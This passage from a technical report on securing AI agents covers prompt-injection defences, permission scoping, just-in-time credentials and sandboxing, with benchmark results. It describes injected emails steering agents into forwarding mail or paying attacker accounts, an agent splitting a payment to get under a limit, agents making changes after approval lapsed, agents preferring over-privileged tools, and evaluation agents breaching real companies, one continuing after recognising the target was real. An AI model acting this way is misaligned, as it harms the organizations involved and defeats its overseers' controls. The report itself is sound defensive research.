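| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
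| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The security test used a planted email asking the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when its task was only to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to act on urgent emails. In that task, the user arguably wanted the messages forwarded, and a policy that allows forwarding when an honest colleague requests it also allows it when an attacker does.

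The two lost tasks failed because Conseca refused actions that the task did not strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it, and the agent could not find another way. The test used twenty tasks that the researchers wrote themselves and one planted email, which is enough to show that the idea works but not how well. Writing the policy can add several seconds to each task.

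*DRIFT* (2025), another system in which a model writes the rules, gives a better idea of how such rules affect task completion on AgentDojo. Without attacks, GPT-4o completed 70.9% of tasks undefended and 71.6% with DRIFT, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 78.3% to 73.4%. Under attack, both models completed more tasks with the rules than without them. The rules can help here because an agent that ignores the injected instruction can still finish the user's task.

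### Tracking where data came from: CaMeL

Progent and Conseca examine what a call contains. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025 under the title *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, also examines where the contents came from. As Tsai and Bagdasarian describe it, CaMeL builds on an older design that keeps the model that plans the work away from untrusted text. The planning model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the accounts agent, the program might be:

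```
for email in read_email("supplier invoices"):
    number  = extract(email, "invoice number")
    invoice = find_invoice(number)
    pay_invoice(invoice.supplier,
                register_account(invoice.supplier),
                invoice.amount)
```

A second, quarantined model reads the email and extracts the invoice number, but it cannot call any tools. The hidden line in Marlow's email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program before any model read the email. At most, the line can change the invoice number so that the agent pays a different real invoice.

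Suppose the planning model had written a worse program that took the account number from the email. CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which tracks which values came from untrusted sources, a record the delegated token lacks. A rule can then forbid any payment to an account number that came from an email.

CaMeL stops nearly every attack on AgentDojo, but agents using it complete far fewer tasks. Two groups that built competing defences reran both CaMeL and Progent. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released code for each and ran the full benchmark. *Kairos* (2026) tried three agent models and used GPT-4.1 to write Progent's rules. Its figures below are averages over the four areas.

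| Rerun | Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| *Kairos*, agent model 1 | Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| *Kairos*, agent model 1 | CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| *Kairos*, agent model 2 | Progent | 5.4% | 82.1% | 70.2% |
| *Kairos*, agent model 2 | CaMeL | 0.4% | 40.4% | 37.0% |
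| *Kairos*, agent model 3 | Progent | 8.0% | 31.8% | 32.0% |
| *Kairos*, agent model 3 | CaMeL | 0% | 26.5% | 26.0% |

With three of the four agents, CaMeL completed about half as many tasks as Progent when there was no attack. This is probably partly because many tasks require the agent to choose its next step based on something it has just read, which a program written in advance handles badly. *ActGov* makes a similar point about policy-based defences in general, which struggle when the legitimate target of an action has to come from outside content. CaMeL also requires developers to rebuild the agent around it, as Shi and colleagues note, whereas Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools.

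Progent did noticeably worse in these reruns than in its developers' own test. The reruns used different models and settings, and researchers have little incentive to tune a rival's system well. The developers also left out two travel attacks that only steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. They considered these unrealistic because an attacker who controls the source of the information could simply change it. The *SecureClaw* rerun covered all 629 cases, so its 24 successful attacks may include some of this kind.

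*Bounded Agents* (2026), whose authors have a competing system, tested Progent with hand-written rules and a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. No attack succeeded, and under attack the agent completed 59.7% of banking cases and 88.5% of office cases. Newer models may resist many of AgentDojo's attacks without help, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, so the rules are probably not the only reason no attack succeeded.

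For an agent that pays invoices, the evidence supports using a few hand-written rules and taking the payee's details from a trusted register. When the steps of a job are known beforehand, a person can write good rules, and CaMeL's losses are also easier to accept. The choice is harder for a general assistant, because generated rules let some attacks through and strict data tracking leaves many tasks unfinished.

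### What incomplete rules cost

Under default deny, forgetting a condition on an allowed tool is more dangerous than forgetting to list a tool. Without the condition, the gateway lets dangerous calls through and nobody notices, whereas an unlisted tool only makes the agent fail at something harmless, and somebody complains.

The accounts policy above has a gap of the second kind. It checks the account number and the upper limit, but not whether the amount matches the invoice. A dishonest supplier already in the register could hide an instruction in its email and receive $4,999 for a $40 invoice, or have the agent pay the same invoice twice. Two more conditions would fix this, but whoever writes the policy has to think of them in advance.

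Even experts write policies with gaps. One of Conseca's published example policies is meant to restrict an agent to recipients at work.com. As printed, its text pattern matches any address that contains "@work.com", so it would also accept one at work.com.attacker.net. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. Progent includes tools that find badly formed and overlapping rules, but they cannot detect a missing condition.

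Some of an agent's actions may also fall outside the policy. Progent can run as a separate proxy, which lets a user protect an agent without changing its code, but the proxy can't check calls to tools built into the agent. Progent's rules also don't apply to the agent's written answers, so they wouldn't stop an injected email from making the agent give the clerk false information.

### Permitted calls with a forbidden result

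Several calls can each comply with the policy and together do something the user has forbidden. Suppose the clerk has told the agent never to pay a supplier more than $5,000 without asking her, and the policy enforces this with its limit on each payment. Marlow then sends an invoice for $12,000. The agent tries to pay it, is refused with a message that mentions the limit, and makes three payments of $4,000, all of which the engine approves. This can happen without an attacker, because an agent trained to get round obstacles might well split the payment as a legitimate way to complete the task.

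To prevent it, the rule has to apply to a total. If $a$ is the proposed payment and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the payments already made to the same supplier that day, the condition becomes

$$a + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \le 5000.$$

The policy engine now needs a reliable record of earlier calls, including other agents' calls and those still in progress. The agent could still pay the remainder the next day, so somebody has to decide what period the limit covers.

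Combinations of different tools can also do harm, and they are harder to check than totals. For example, an agent that may read contracts and email suppliers can send one supplier the terms of another's contract. Tracking the origin of data, as CaMeL does, can catch this because the contract's text is still marked as confidential when it reaches the email. Tracking origin does not by itself add up payments or other repeated actions. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of flooding an inbox with emails that would each be harmless alone. Conseca checks each action without regard to earlier ones, and they consider rules for whole sequences difficult because a sequence can be of any length.

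Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions and enforcement at the moment of the call as the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents. The section on human approval describes one response to the first, a monitor that tracks the cumulative effects of an agent's actions. An attacker can also extract information from the pattern of calls that a policy denies, an attack that *guardscope* lists as causality laundering.

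The user may also forbid something after the policy has been written. In the morning, the clerk asks the agent to pay the week's invoices, and an hour later tells it to hold the payment to Marlow's because the paper arrived damaged. A policy generated from the first request still allows that payment. Discarding the policy and starting over would be safe, but the clerk would have to approve every other payment again.

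Wang and colleagues deal with this by keeping a graph that links every permission to the instructions and facts it depends on. When one of these changes, their system cancels only the permissions that depended on it. If a traveller changes the date for one of two passengers, that passenger's chosen flight is no longer authorized, but the other passenger's booking stands. They tested the system with three models on simulated airline and retail tasks, and report that agents acted more safely than with existing guards and still completed tasks well. A developer still has to write the rules that define the dependencies in each area of work, so this approach also has the problem of incomplete rules.

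## Just-in-time access and permissions scoped to the task

A gateway can block a fraudulent payment, but the payment credential it holds is always valid, and a thief who copies that credential may be able to use it without going through the gateway. Just-in-time access limits how long such a credential exists and what it can do.

### What standing privilege costs

A rough way to measure standing privilege is to multiply the number of permissions by the hours for which the agent holds them. Suppose the accounts agent has a permanent payment key that covers five operations: paying an invoice, issuing a refund, adding a payee, changing a payee's bank details and reading statements. Over a week, that comes to

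$$5 \text{ permissions} \times 168 \text{ hours} = 840 \text{ permission-hours}.$$

Now suppose the agent gets a separate key for each invoice, which lasts ten minutes and can only pay that invoice. If it pays 30 invoices a week, the total is

$$30 \text{ keys} \times 1 \text{ permission} \times \tfrac{1}{6} \text{ hour} = 5 \text{ permission-hours}.$$

Exposure falls by more than 99%. The real reduction is larger, because this calculation counts permission to pay one named invoice the same as permission to pay anybody.

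The agent has nothing to pay during most of the 840 permission-hours, but those hours still matter because a copied key works then too. The token in the PocketOS incident sat in a file until an agent with a different job found it.

Accounts and agents often have permissions they don't use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a Microsoft analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also describes a coding agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in projects called repositories. One common type of access token lets the agent use about 40 tools in every repository its user can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes. The agent needs only two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository. Security researchers have reported an attack in which text planted in a public repository led an agent to publish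 its user's private code. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this, but the agent would then be unable to fix a bug when its user asked.

### Issuing a credential for one call

With just-in-time access, the accounts agent would pay Marlow's invoice like this:

1. **Request.** The agent's application asks the token service for permission to pay Marlow Paper's invoice of $1,840 to the account ending in 2210.
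2. **Check.** The token service verifies which agent is asking and for whom, and confirms that the clerk's task is still open. It then checks that the proposed payment belongs to that task and matches the invoice and the supplier register.
3. **Issue.** The token service creates a credential that works only for this invoice, amount and account, and only for the next ten minutes.
4. **Use.** The gateway attaches the credential to the payment request. The payment service moves the money and marks the credential as spent, so a second attempt fails.
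5. **Expiry.** After ten minutes the credential stops working, whether or not the agent has used it.
6. **Revocation.** If the clerk cancels the task sooner, the token service cancels the credential.

The time limit can depend on how much damage the permission could do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of an hour for reading and 20 minutes for writing. Existing services don't always allow such short limits. GitHub can issue tokens restricted to named repositories and permissions, but they last an hour, so a shorter limit requires revoking the token early or putting a proxy in front of GitHub. Revocation takes time to reach every service, and requests already sent may still go through.

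The agent can't work when the token service is down, and an attacker who takes control of the service can issue any credential it can create.

### The credential needed to ask for a credential

The token service only answers authorized requests, so the agent's application needs an initial credential before it can request others. This is called the bootstrap problem. If the initial credential is a password in a configuration file, the company has recreated standing privilege, because anyone who steals the password can request payment keys at any time.

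The usual solution is for the platform that runs the agent to issue it a short-lived workload identity, such as the SPIFFE document that the accounts agent already uses, so the developer doesn't have to store a password. This document should carry no permission to read email or pay invoices. It only lets the application request a token from the token service, which still requires evidence of an open task. This arrangement depends on trusting the platform, because an attacker who controls the server can obtain an identity document for any program on it.

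A hijacked agent will also pass the identity check, so the token service has to examine the task and the proposed call as well.

An agent may also obtain new credentials from outside the company's token service. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent allowed to spend $20 on a cloud computer with read-only access. The order and payment are correct, but the provider returns a computer with administrator rights. Zhu and Wang propose a broker that quarantines whatever the provider returns, checks what access it actually gives, and activates it only if that access fits the task. The agent never sees the raw credential and must make its requests through the broker. Their implementation accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, but they had prepared these test cases themselves.

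### Predicting what a task needs

Scoping access to a task requires working out which permissions the task needs. One approach is to train a classifier that estimates from the task description how likely the task is to need each permission. The system then grants the permissions that score above a threshold.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, from September 2026, tests this on 600 invented office tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task has a label listing which of 15 permissions it needs, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The study used 500 tasks for training and 100 for testing, and compared three classifiers:

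- a simple statistical model based on word frequencies;
- RoBERTa-large, a small language model by current standards, which the study trained on the 500 tasks;
- Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model that received only instructions and six examples.

The thresholds depended on risk. A high-risk permission needed a score of 0.7, a medium-risk one 0.5 and a low-risk one 0.3. (The word-frequency model used 0.5 throughout.)

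| Classifier | Tasks given an unneeded permission | Tasks denied a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

RoBERTa-large granted fewer unneeded permissions, but it left about one task in five without a permission it needed. Claude Haiku blocked about half as many tasks and gave more of them excess access. Changing the thresholds reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In the next table, excess risk is the average weight of the unneeded permissions per task, with high-risk permissions weighted 3, medium-risk 2 and low-risk 1.

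| Thresholds (high, medium, low risk) | RoBERTa-large: tasks with all they need | RoBERTa-large: excess risk | Claude Haiku: tasks with all they need | Claude Haiku: excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 73% | 0.42 | 78% | 0.67 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 79% | 0.53 | 86% | 0.91 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 79% | 0.63 | 89% | 1.12 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 84% | 0.97 | 90% | 2.88 |

With Claude Haiku, going from the third row to the fourth lets one more task in a hundred proceed but more than doubles the excess risk. The study argues that a security gate should lean towards denial, because a missing permission gives an attacker nothing. But a task without a needed permission either fails or turns into a request to a person, and a company handling 100 tasks a day would have between 11 and 21 such tasks at the standard thresholds. No setting met both of the requirements for real use that the study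 set before its experiments: fewer than 10% of tasks denied a needed permission, and an average precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needs) of at least 0.90.

Changing the permissions and rules may help more than improving the classifier. A single permission, reading the database, accounted for a third of RoBERTa-large's excess risk at the recommended thresholds, because it covers both harmless and sensitive data. Splitting it into two permissions would let any classifier grant access to the harmless data alone. Replacing the model's decision on external email with a fixed list of cases also reduced the share of tasks denied a needed permission from 21% to 18%.

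The study reports that its full system removed 84.4% of the risk-weighted access that an agent with all 15 permissions would have, compared with 27.9% for limits based on department alone. This measure makes the system look better than it is, because it also counts permissions removed by mistake, and a system that granted nothing would score 100%. All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the result doesn't cover malicious ones. Like the model that writes Conseca's policies, the classifier never sees the emails an agent reads later, but according to the study, it would grant too much access if an attacker could influence the task description.

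A task description also leaves out details. "Pay this week's invoices" is enough to predict that the accounts agent will need to read email and make payments, but not which invoices it will find. A classifier could label the task at the start as one that may include payments, and the token service could then limit each payment key to one invoice when the agent requests the key.

### Testing a permission by removing it

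A more direct way to test whether a task needs a permission is to remove it and see whether the task still succeeds. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the instruction files that developers leave in a repository for coding agents. An attacker can add a harmful instruction to such a file.

In one example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, but the instruction file also includes a step to upload an archive to an outside server. A language model translates that step into three permissions: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the server. Aletheia runs the task once with all three permissions, then three more times from the same starting files, removing a different permission each time. If the renamed function passes its tests both with and without the connection to the server, the task didn't need that connection, and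 Aletheia flags the instruction file as suspicious.

Aletheia flagged all 314 attack files in the test and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Each file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average, which is affordable for a file that many later tasks will use, but slow for checking every request to an agent. Aletheia also requires a task that can be repeated safely and tests that define success, which a programmer often has and an accounts department usually doesn't. It can only detect attacks that need extra access, so it would miss the false bank details in Marlow's email, because the task already needs permission to pay.

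### Agents that choose the stronger tool

Even a well-chosen set of permissions may give an agent several ways to do the same job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the earlier finding that 6 of 11 agents often chose an over-privileged tool. The researchers wrote 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and checked that any of the six could complete the task alone. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system, or write directly to the database and skip that system's checks.

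The rates ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Yang and colleagues counted a case if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. The first call to each ordinary tool always returned a temporary error, so these rates don't describe ordinary working conditions. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

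*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same scenarios with and without tool errors. Qwen3-8B chose a powerful tool too early in 56.6% of scenarios with errors, but used one in only 8.1% when every tool worked. For a larger Qwen model, the figures were 63.4% and 6.1%. The study did not run the error-free version on the strongest models, but its results suggest that a just-in-time system will receive many requests for more powerful tools during an outage, when the agent only needs to try again.

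General safety training does not reliably stop agents from choosing more privilege than a task needs. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It made one Qwen model much less likely to do harm, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically for least privilege worked better, reducing the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27.0%.

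### Showing the agent what access costs

An agent can't prefer the weaker tool if it doesn't know which one that is. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes putting a price on access and showing it to the model. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow more for a limited time, within a range set by its owner, and pays for them from a budget that refills gradually. When the budget is empty, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline. The cost per minute is

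$$\rho = s \sum_{g} h_g\, w_g,$$

where $w_g$ is the power of each borrowed permission $g$ (1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administering), $h_g$ is a surcharge that grows when the agent has made many recent requests, and $s$ depends on how dangerous the combination is. Three properties determine $s$: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data, and the ability to send data out or change things. With one of them, $s$ is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer refuses any request that would combine all three, whatever the budget.

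For a coding agent working on a public repository, read access uses $1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ units a minute, while read and write access together use $3 \times (1 + 3) = 12$. In the paper's example, an agent that reads first and borrows write access only when it is ready to make the fix uses 93 units. Borrowing read and write access together for 20 minutes from the start would use 240. These numbers come from a simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, and nobody has yet built the complete system.

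The budget also limits the permission-hours calculated at the start of this section, with each permission weighted by how powerful it is. Over any period, the weighted total cannot exceed the opening budget plus any refills and anything the owner adds, except for a small excess while revocations take effect. The limit holds even if the model ignores how much of the budget each permission uses, but only if the issuer controls every credential the agent can reach.

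Parkinson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the proposal, tested whether models respond to this information. They added a note to each tool's description giving its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, but did not enforce any restrictions. They compared the notes alone, a written instruction alone, and both together. The instruction told models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after an error. The table shows, for five of the eight models, the share of scenarios completed without using a powerful tool.

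| Model | No help | Cost notes | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The notes changed behaviour mostly by delaying the use of powerful tools. Qwen3.5-397B chose a powerful tool too early in 38.4% of scenarios without notes and 19.1% with them. In most of the scenarios that made up the difference, it tried all three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one, although retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. The written instruction helped more, probably because it told the agent to retry. Claude's scores were low because it usually stopped after the three errors and reported the failure, which is safe but leaves the task undone.

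Notes about a tool's typical response time did not reduce early use of powerful tools in any of the eight models, so the effect of the privilege notes came from the information about privilege and not from the extra text. In a smaller test on two Qwen models, the privilege notes kept most of their effect when 30% of the costs were random. This is useful if labels are imperfect, but also means that an attacker who can edit tool descriptions could steer the agent towards a dangerous tool. The test used fixed costs, so it is still unknown how models would respond to a running price and a budget that can run out.

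### When permission lapses before the action takes effect

The clerk could withdraw her approval for Marlow's invoice within the ten minutes, after the token service has issued the payment key but before the money moves. A check that the invoice is still current would pass because the invoice has not changed, and the agent would make a payment that nobody now authorizes.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, which checks authority at the moment a change becomes permanent. The change is allowed only if an approval for exactly that action is still in force, the facts the approval depended on still hold, any required earlier steps are complete, and nobody has cancelled the branch of work that led to the request.

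All this evidence has to belong to the same approval. Suppose the clerk approves a payment of $1,840, and Marlow then corrects the invoice to $2,100. The clerk approves the new amount but later withdraws that approval, while the old one stays live. If a system checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current invoice, both checks will pass, even though there is no live approval for $2,100.

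If one service holds both the approvals and the money, it can check the approval and make the payment in a single atomic operation. If the services are separate, the approval service can issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact payment. The payment service then marks the reservation as used in the same operation that moves the money. If the clerk withdraws her approval after the reservation is issued, the payment can still go through until the reservation expires, so this method shortens the period of risk but doesn't eliminate it.

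Santos-Grueiro found 17 published and fixed security flaws of this general kind in three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it. For example, one flaw let OpenClaw run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. In the other twelve, the approval never covered what the product did, as when Cursor showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments.

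He also tested whether agents notice when they are no longer authorized to make a change. Five models carried out office-style tasks under instructions that allowed a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. The table shows how often each model completed the task with an unauthorized change when nothing prevented it.

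| Model | No signal | Told of the change | Could look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because they leave out runs that its provider's safety filter blocked. The first column is partly unfair to the models, since in many runs they had no way to discover the change. But even when they could have discovered it with their ordinary reading tools, every model made an unauthorized change more than half the time. A status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. It helped the other models much less, which checked it less often.

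When the service itself checked authority at the moment of each write, no unauthorized change got through. The design guaranteed this result, because the service and the test applied the same rule. The check's effect on normal work is more informative. It added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took around 50, and it refused none of the legitimate changes in these office tasks. A refusal also didn't always end the agent's work. In a separate test with coding tasks, three of the models lost permission to publish to the live site without being told. After the refusal, they published to a test site instead in 11 of 12 runs, as their instructions allowed.

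### Harm within the permitted window

A time limit on access can't stop an action that finishes before the access expires. The agent in the PocketOS incident deleted the database with a single request, so a ten-minute token with the same permissions would have allowed just as much damage. A token that could only manage web domains would have prevented the deletion, even if it never expired.

A narrow key also doesn't prevent harm that the check made before issuing it failed to catch. A payment key tied to Marlow's registered account doesn't stop Marlow from billing for paper it never delivered, because the invoice, the amount and the account all match. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* acknowledges that its budget "limits exposure rather than harm". It recommends either forbidding permissions whose misuse can't be undone or requiring approval for each use.

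Temporary read access is a particular problem because the agent keeps what it has read after the permission ends. In the paper's simulated attack, a hijacked coding agent gained access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. The proposed system marks the whole session as having seen private data, so the issuer refused the agent permission to publish both during and after that access. But the issuer can only refuse permissions it controls, so an agent with another connection to the internet could still send the code out that way.

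## Network segmentation and sandboxes

Sandboxes and network segmentation can limit what an agent's computer connects to. An agent that has read private code cannot leak it if its computer has no connection to anywhere the code could go.

### The parts of an isolated environment

The accounts agent's model may run on its developer's servers, but the application that carries out its tool calls can run on a computer the company controls. The company might set these limits on that application:

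```
user           ordinary account, cannot become administrator
read           program files, /work/invoices
write          /work/invoices, /tmp
hidden         everything else, including staff folders and saved passwords
connect to     the proxy only
proxy allows   mail server, invoice database, payment service
```

Running an agent as an ordinary user prevents it from removing its other limits. On Linux, the administrator account, root, can change file permissions and rewrite the firewall, so an agent running as root could remove those limits. The operating system applies the same limits to every program the agent starts, so the agent can't get around them by writing a script and running that instead.

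The company puts the sandbox in its own network zone and keeps payroll and staff laptops in others. A firewall lets traffic leave the agent's zone only through a proxy, a program that receives each request and forwards it if the destination is on the egress allowlist.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) describe a strict environment of this kind that they built for coding agents. Making its allowlist reliable took considerable work. The proxy runs under an account that the agent can't control, and the firewall rejects any outside connection that bypasses the proxy. The proxy checks a site's name against the list, then checks the IP address behind the name. Without the second check, someone who controls an allowed name could point it at a machine inside the company's network. Before each run, automatic tests try to get past the restrictions, and the agent starts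 only if every restriction holds.

### A proxy that holds the credentials

Like the accounts agent's gateway, the proxy can keep keys and passwords out of the agent's reach. A payment would then work like this:

1. The agent's application sends the proxy a payment request with a placeholder where the payment key should be.
2. The proxy checks that the payment service is on the allowlist.
3. It removes any credential in the request and inserts the real key, which it stores outside the sandbox.
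4. It opens its own encrypted connection to the payment service and forwards the request.
5. It passes the result back, after deleting the key from any reply that repeats it.

The removal in step 3 closes a gap in the allowlist. An attacker may have an account with the same payment or storage company that the agent uses. If an injected instruction supplied the attacker's key, the agent could upload documents to that account without contacting a forbidden address.

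A hijacked agent can't reveal a key it has never seen, but it can still use the key through the proxy. In the PocketOS incident, a proxy would have kept the token out of the file where the agent found it. But if the proxy had added that same token to every request to Railway, the agent could still have deleted the database, so the key's permissions still have to be narrow.

### Why file limits and network limits depend on each other

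Suppose the accounts agent can open only certain files but can connect to any server. It has to read invoices and supplier details to do its job, so an injected instruction can make it send them to a stranger's server. File limits can't prevent this without also blocking the files the agent needs for its work.

With network limits alone, the agent can't contact the stranger, but it can damage anything on the computer, including its user's own documents. It can also change files that other programs rely on. If it edits a script that the backup program runs each night, the agent's instructions will run outside the sandbox, using the backup program's network connection.

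Davidovich and colleagues made most of the file system read-only but left every file readable. Their file limits therefore prevent tampering, but only the network limits can keep data secret. Their network allowlist had 205 sites, chosen because programmers commonly need them. A list that long is hard to vet, because the agent can leak data through any site where it can post something that a stranger can read.

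### The fraudulent payment, seen from the network

Neither kind of limit stops the payment to Marlow Paper's supposed new account. The payment service is on the allowlist because the agent has to pay invoices, so the proxy adds the key and the payment goes through. The allowlist restricts where a request goes, and here only the request's contents are wrong.

The sandbox does better against other instructions that the same email might contain:

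| Hidden instruction | Result in the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Upload the supplier list to an outside server | Blocked: the address is not on the allowlist |
| Download and run a program | Blocked at the download |
| Search staff folders for passwords | Fails: the agent can't read those folders |
| Send the money through another payment company | Blocked: the address is not on the allowlist |
| Email the supplier list to a stranger | Allowed if the agent can send mail through the mail server |
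| Pay a real invoice into the attacker's account | Allowed |

Segmentation can help with the last row if the company splits the job in two. One agent reads the email in a zone with no route to the payment service. It can pass on only an invoice number, through a small program that rejects anything else. A second program, in another zone, looks up the invoice and the supplier's registered account and makes the payment. As with CaMeL, a hidden line in the email can at most change which invoice gets paid, and the company loses some flexibility. But here the protection comes from the network layout.

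### What strict limits cost

An agent that meets a blocked address or a read-only folder may fail at its task or spend longer on it. Davidovich and colleagues measured both effects in August 2026. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as building a program from its source code. They tested 12 coding agents, each a model paired with the software that runs it, and gave every agent three attempts at each task under three policies:

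- **Control:** the agent runs as root, with an open network and a writable file system.
- **Non-root:** the agent runs as an ordinary user and has no other limits on files or network.
- **Strict:** the agent also has the 205-site allowlist, a file system that is read-only outside its working folders, and further restrictions on gaining privileges.

Every agent completed fewer tasks under the strict policy and cost more to run. The drop in success ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, and the rise in cost from 16.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 167.3% for Grok 4.5. Grok kept its success rate up by spending more, while Luna spent little more and failed more often:

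| Policy | Grok 4.5: tasks completed | Grok 4.5: cost of all 89 tasks | GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Luna: cost of all 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 82.0% | $46.20 | 71.9% | $13.28 |
| Non-root | 73.0% | $81.59 | 56.6% | $14.25 |
| Strict | 74.9% | $123.49 | 53.9% | $15.41 |

Part of the drop was unavoidable, because seven tasks required something that the strict policy forbids. On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when agents lost administrator rights, and then to 65.1% under the strict policy. Three quarters of the loss came from removing administrator rights, presumably because many of the tasks involve installing software for the whole machine. A company that already runs its agents as ordinary users would lose less than two percentage points on average by adding the allowlist and the file limits, although some agents would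 cost much more to run.

The losses were also predictable, falling mostly on tasks whose usual solution the strict policy blocked. The benchmark's own model solution still worked for 50 tasks, and the agents' success rate on these hardly changed (73.8% to 71.8%). For the other 32, the researchers had to write a new solution that obeyed the policy. Success on those fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost rose to 2.6 times what it had been. An owner can therefore estimate the losses before deploying an agent by checking whether a known way of doing the job still works inside the sandbox. The accounts agent uses a few fixed tools and installs no software, so its losses would probably be small.

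Agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. The share of runs that stopped early rose from 2.4% to 2.7%, and most of the extra failures were runs that ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. The researchers ran two tasks with Luna 100 times each under the strict policy and read all 200 records. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, almost always because the agent abandoned the blocked route and built a substitute, for example by compiling its own copy of a tool. The agents learned about the limits only from error messages. Listing the limits in their instructions might save some of this effort, but the study did not test that.

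The results come from one benchmark with three attempts per task, so small differences between agents mean little. The researchers work for Accomplish AI, which also paid for the tests. They measured how the limits affected the agents' performance but did not test whether the limits would stop an attack.

### Isolation that was never in place

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents they were testing had attacked real people or organizations over the internet. In most of these tests, the agent had to break into a simulated computer system and retrieve hidden text, an exercise known as capture the flag. The testers had switched off safeguards that the models have in commercial use, to measure what the models could do.

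Anthropic's agents worked in an environment run by an outside partner, Irregular. Complete isolation from the internet was supposed to contain them, and their instructions told them that they had no internet access. But the two companies had misunderstood each other, and the machines had a working connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which a Claude model broke into real systems. Three organizations suffered direct breaches:

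- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the site that hosted it took it down. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used.
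- An unreleased research model broke into a company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The false statement about internet access probably made matters worse, because the models assumed that most of what they found was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that the company's system was real but continued anyway.

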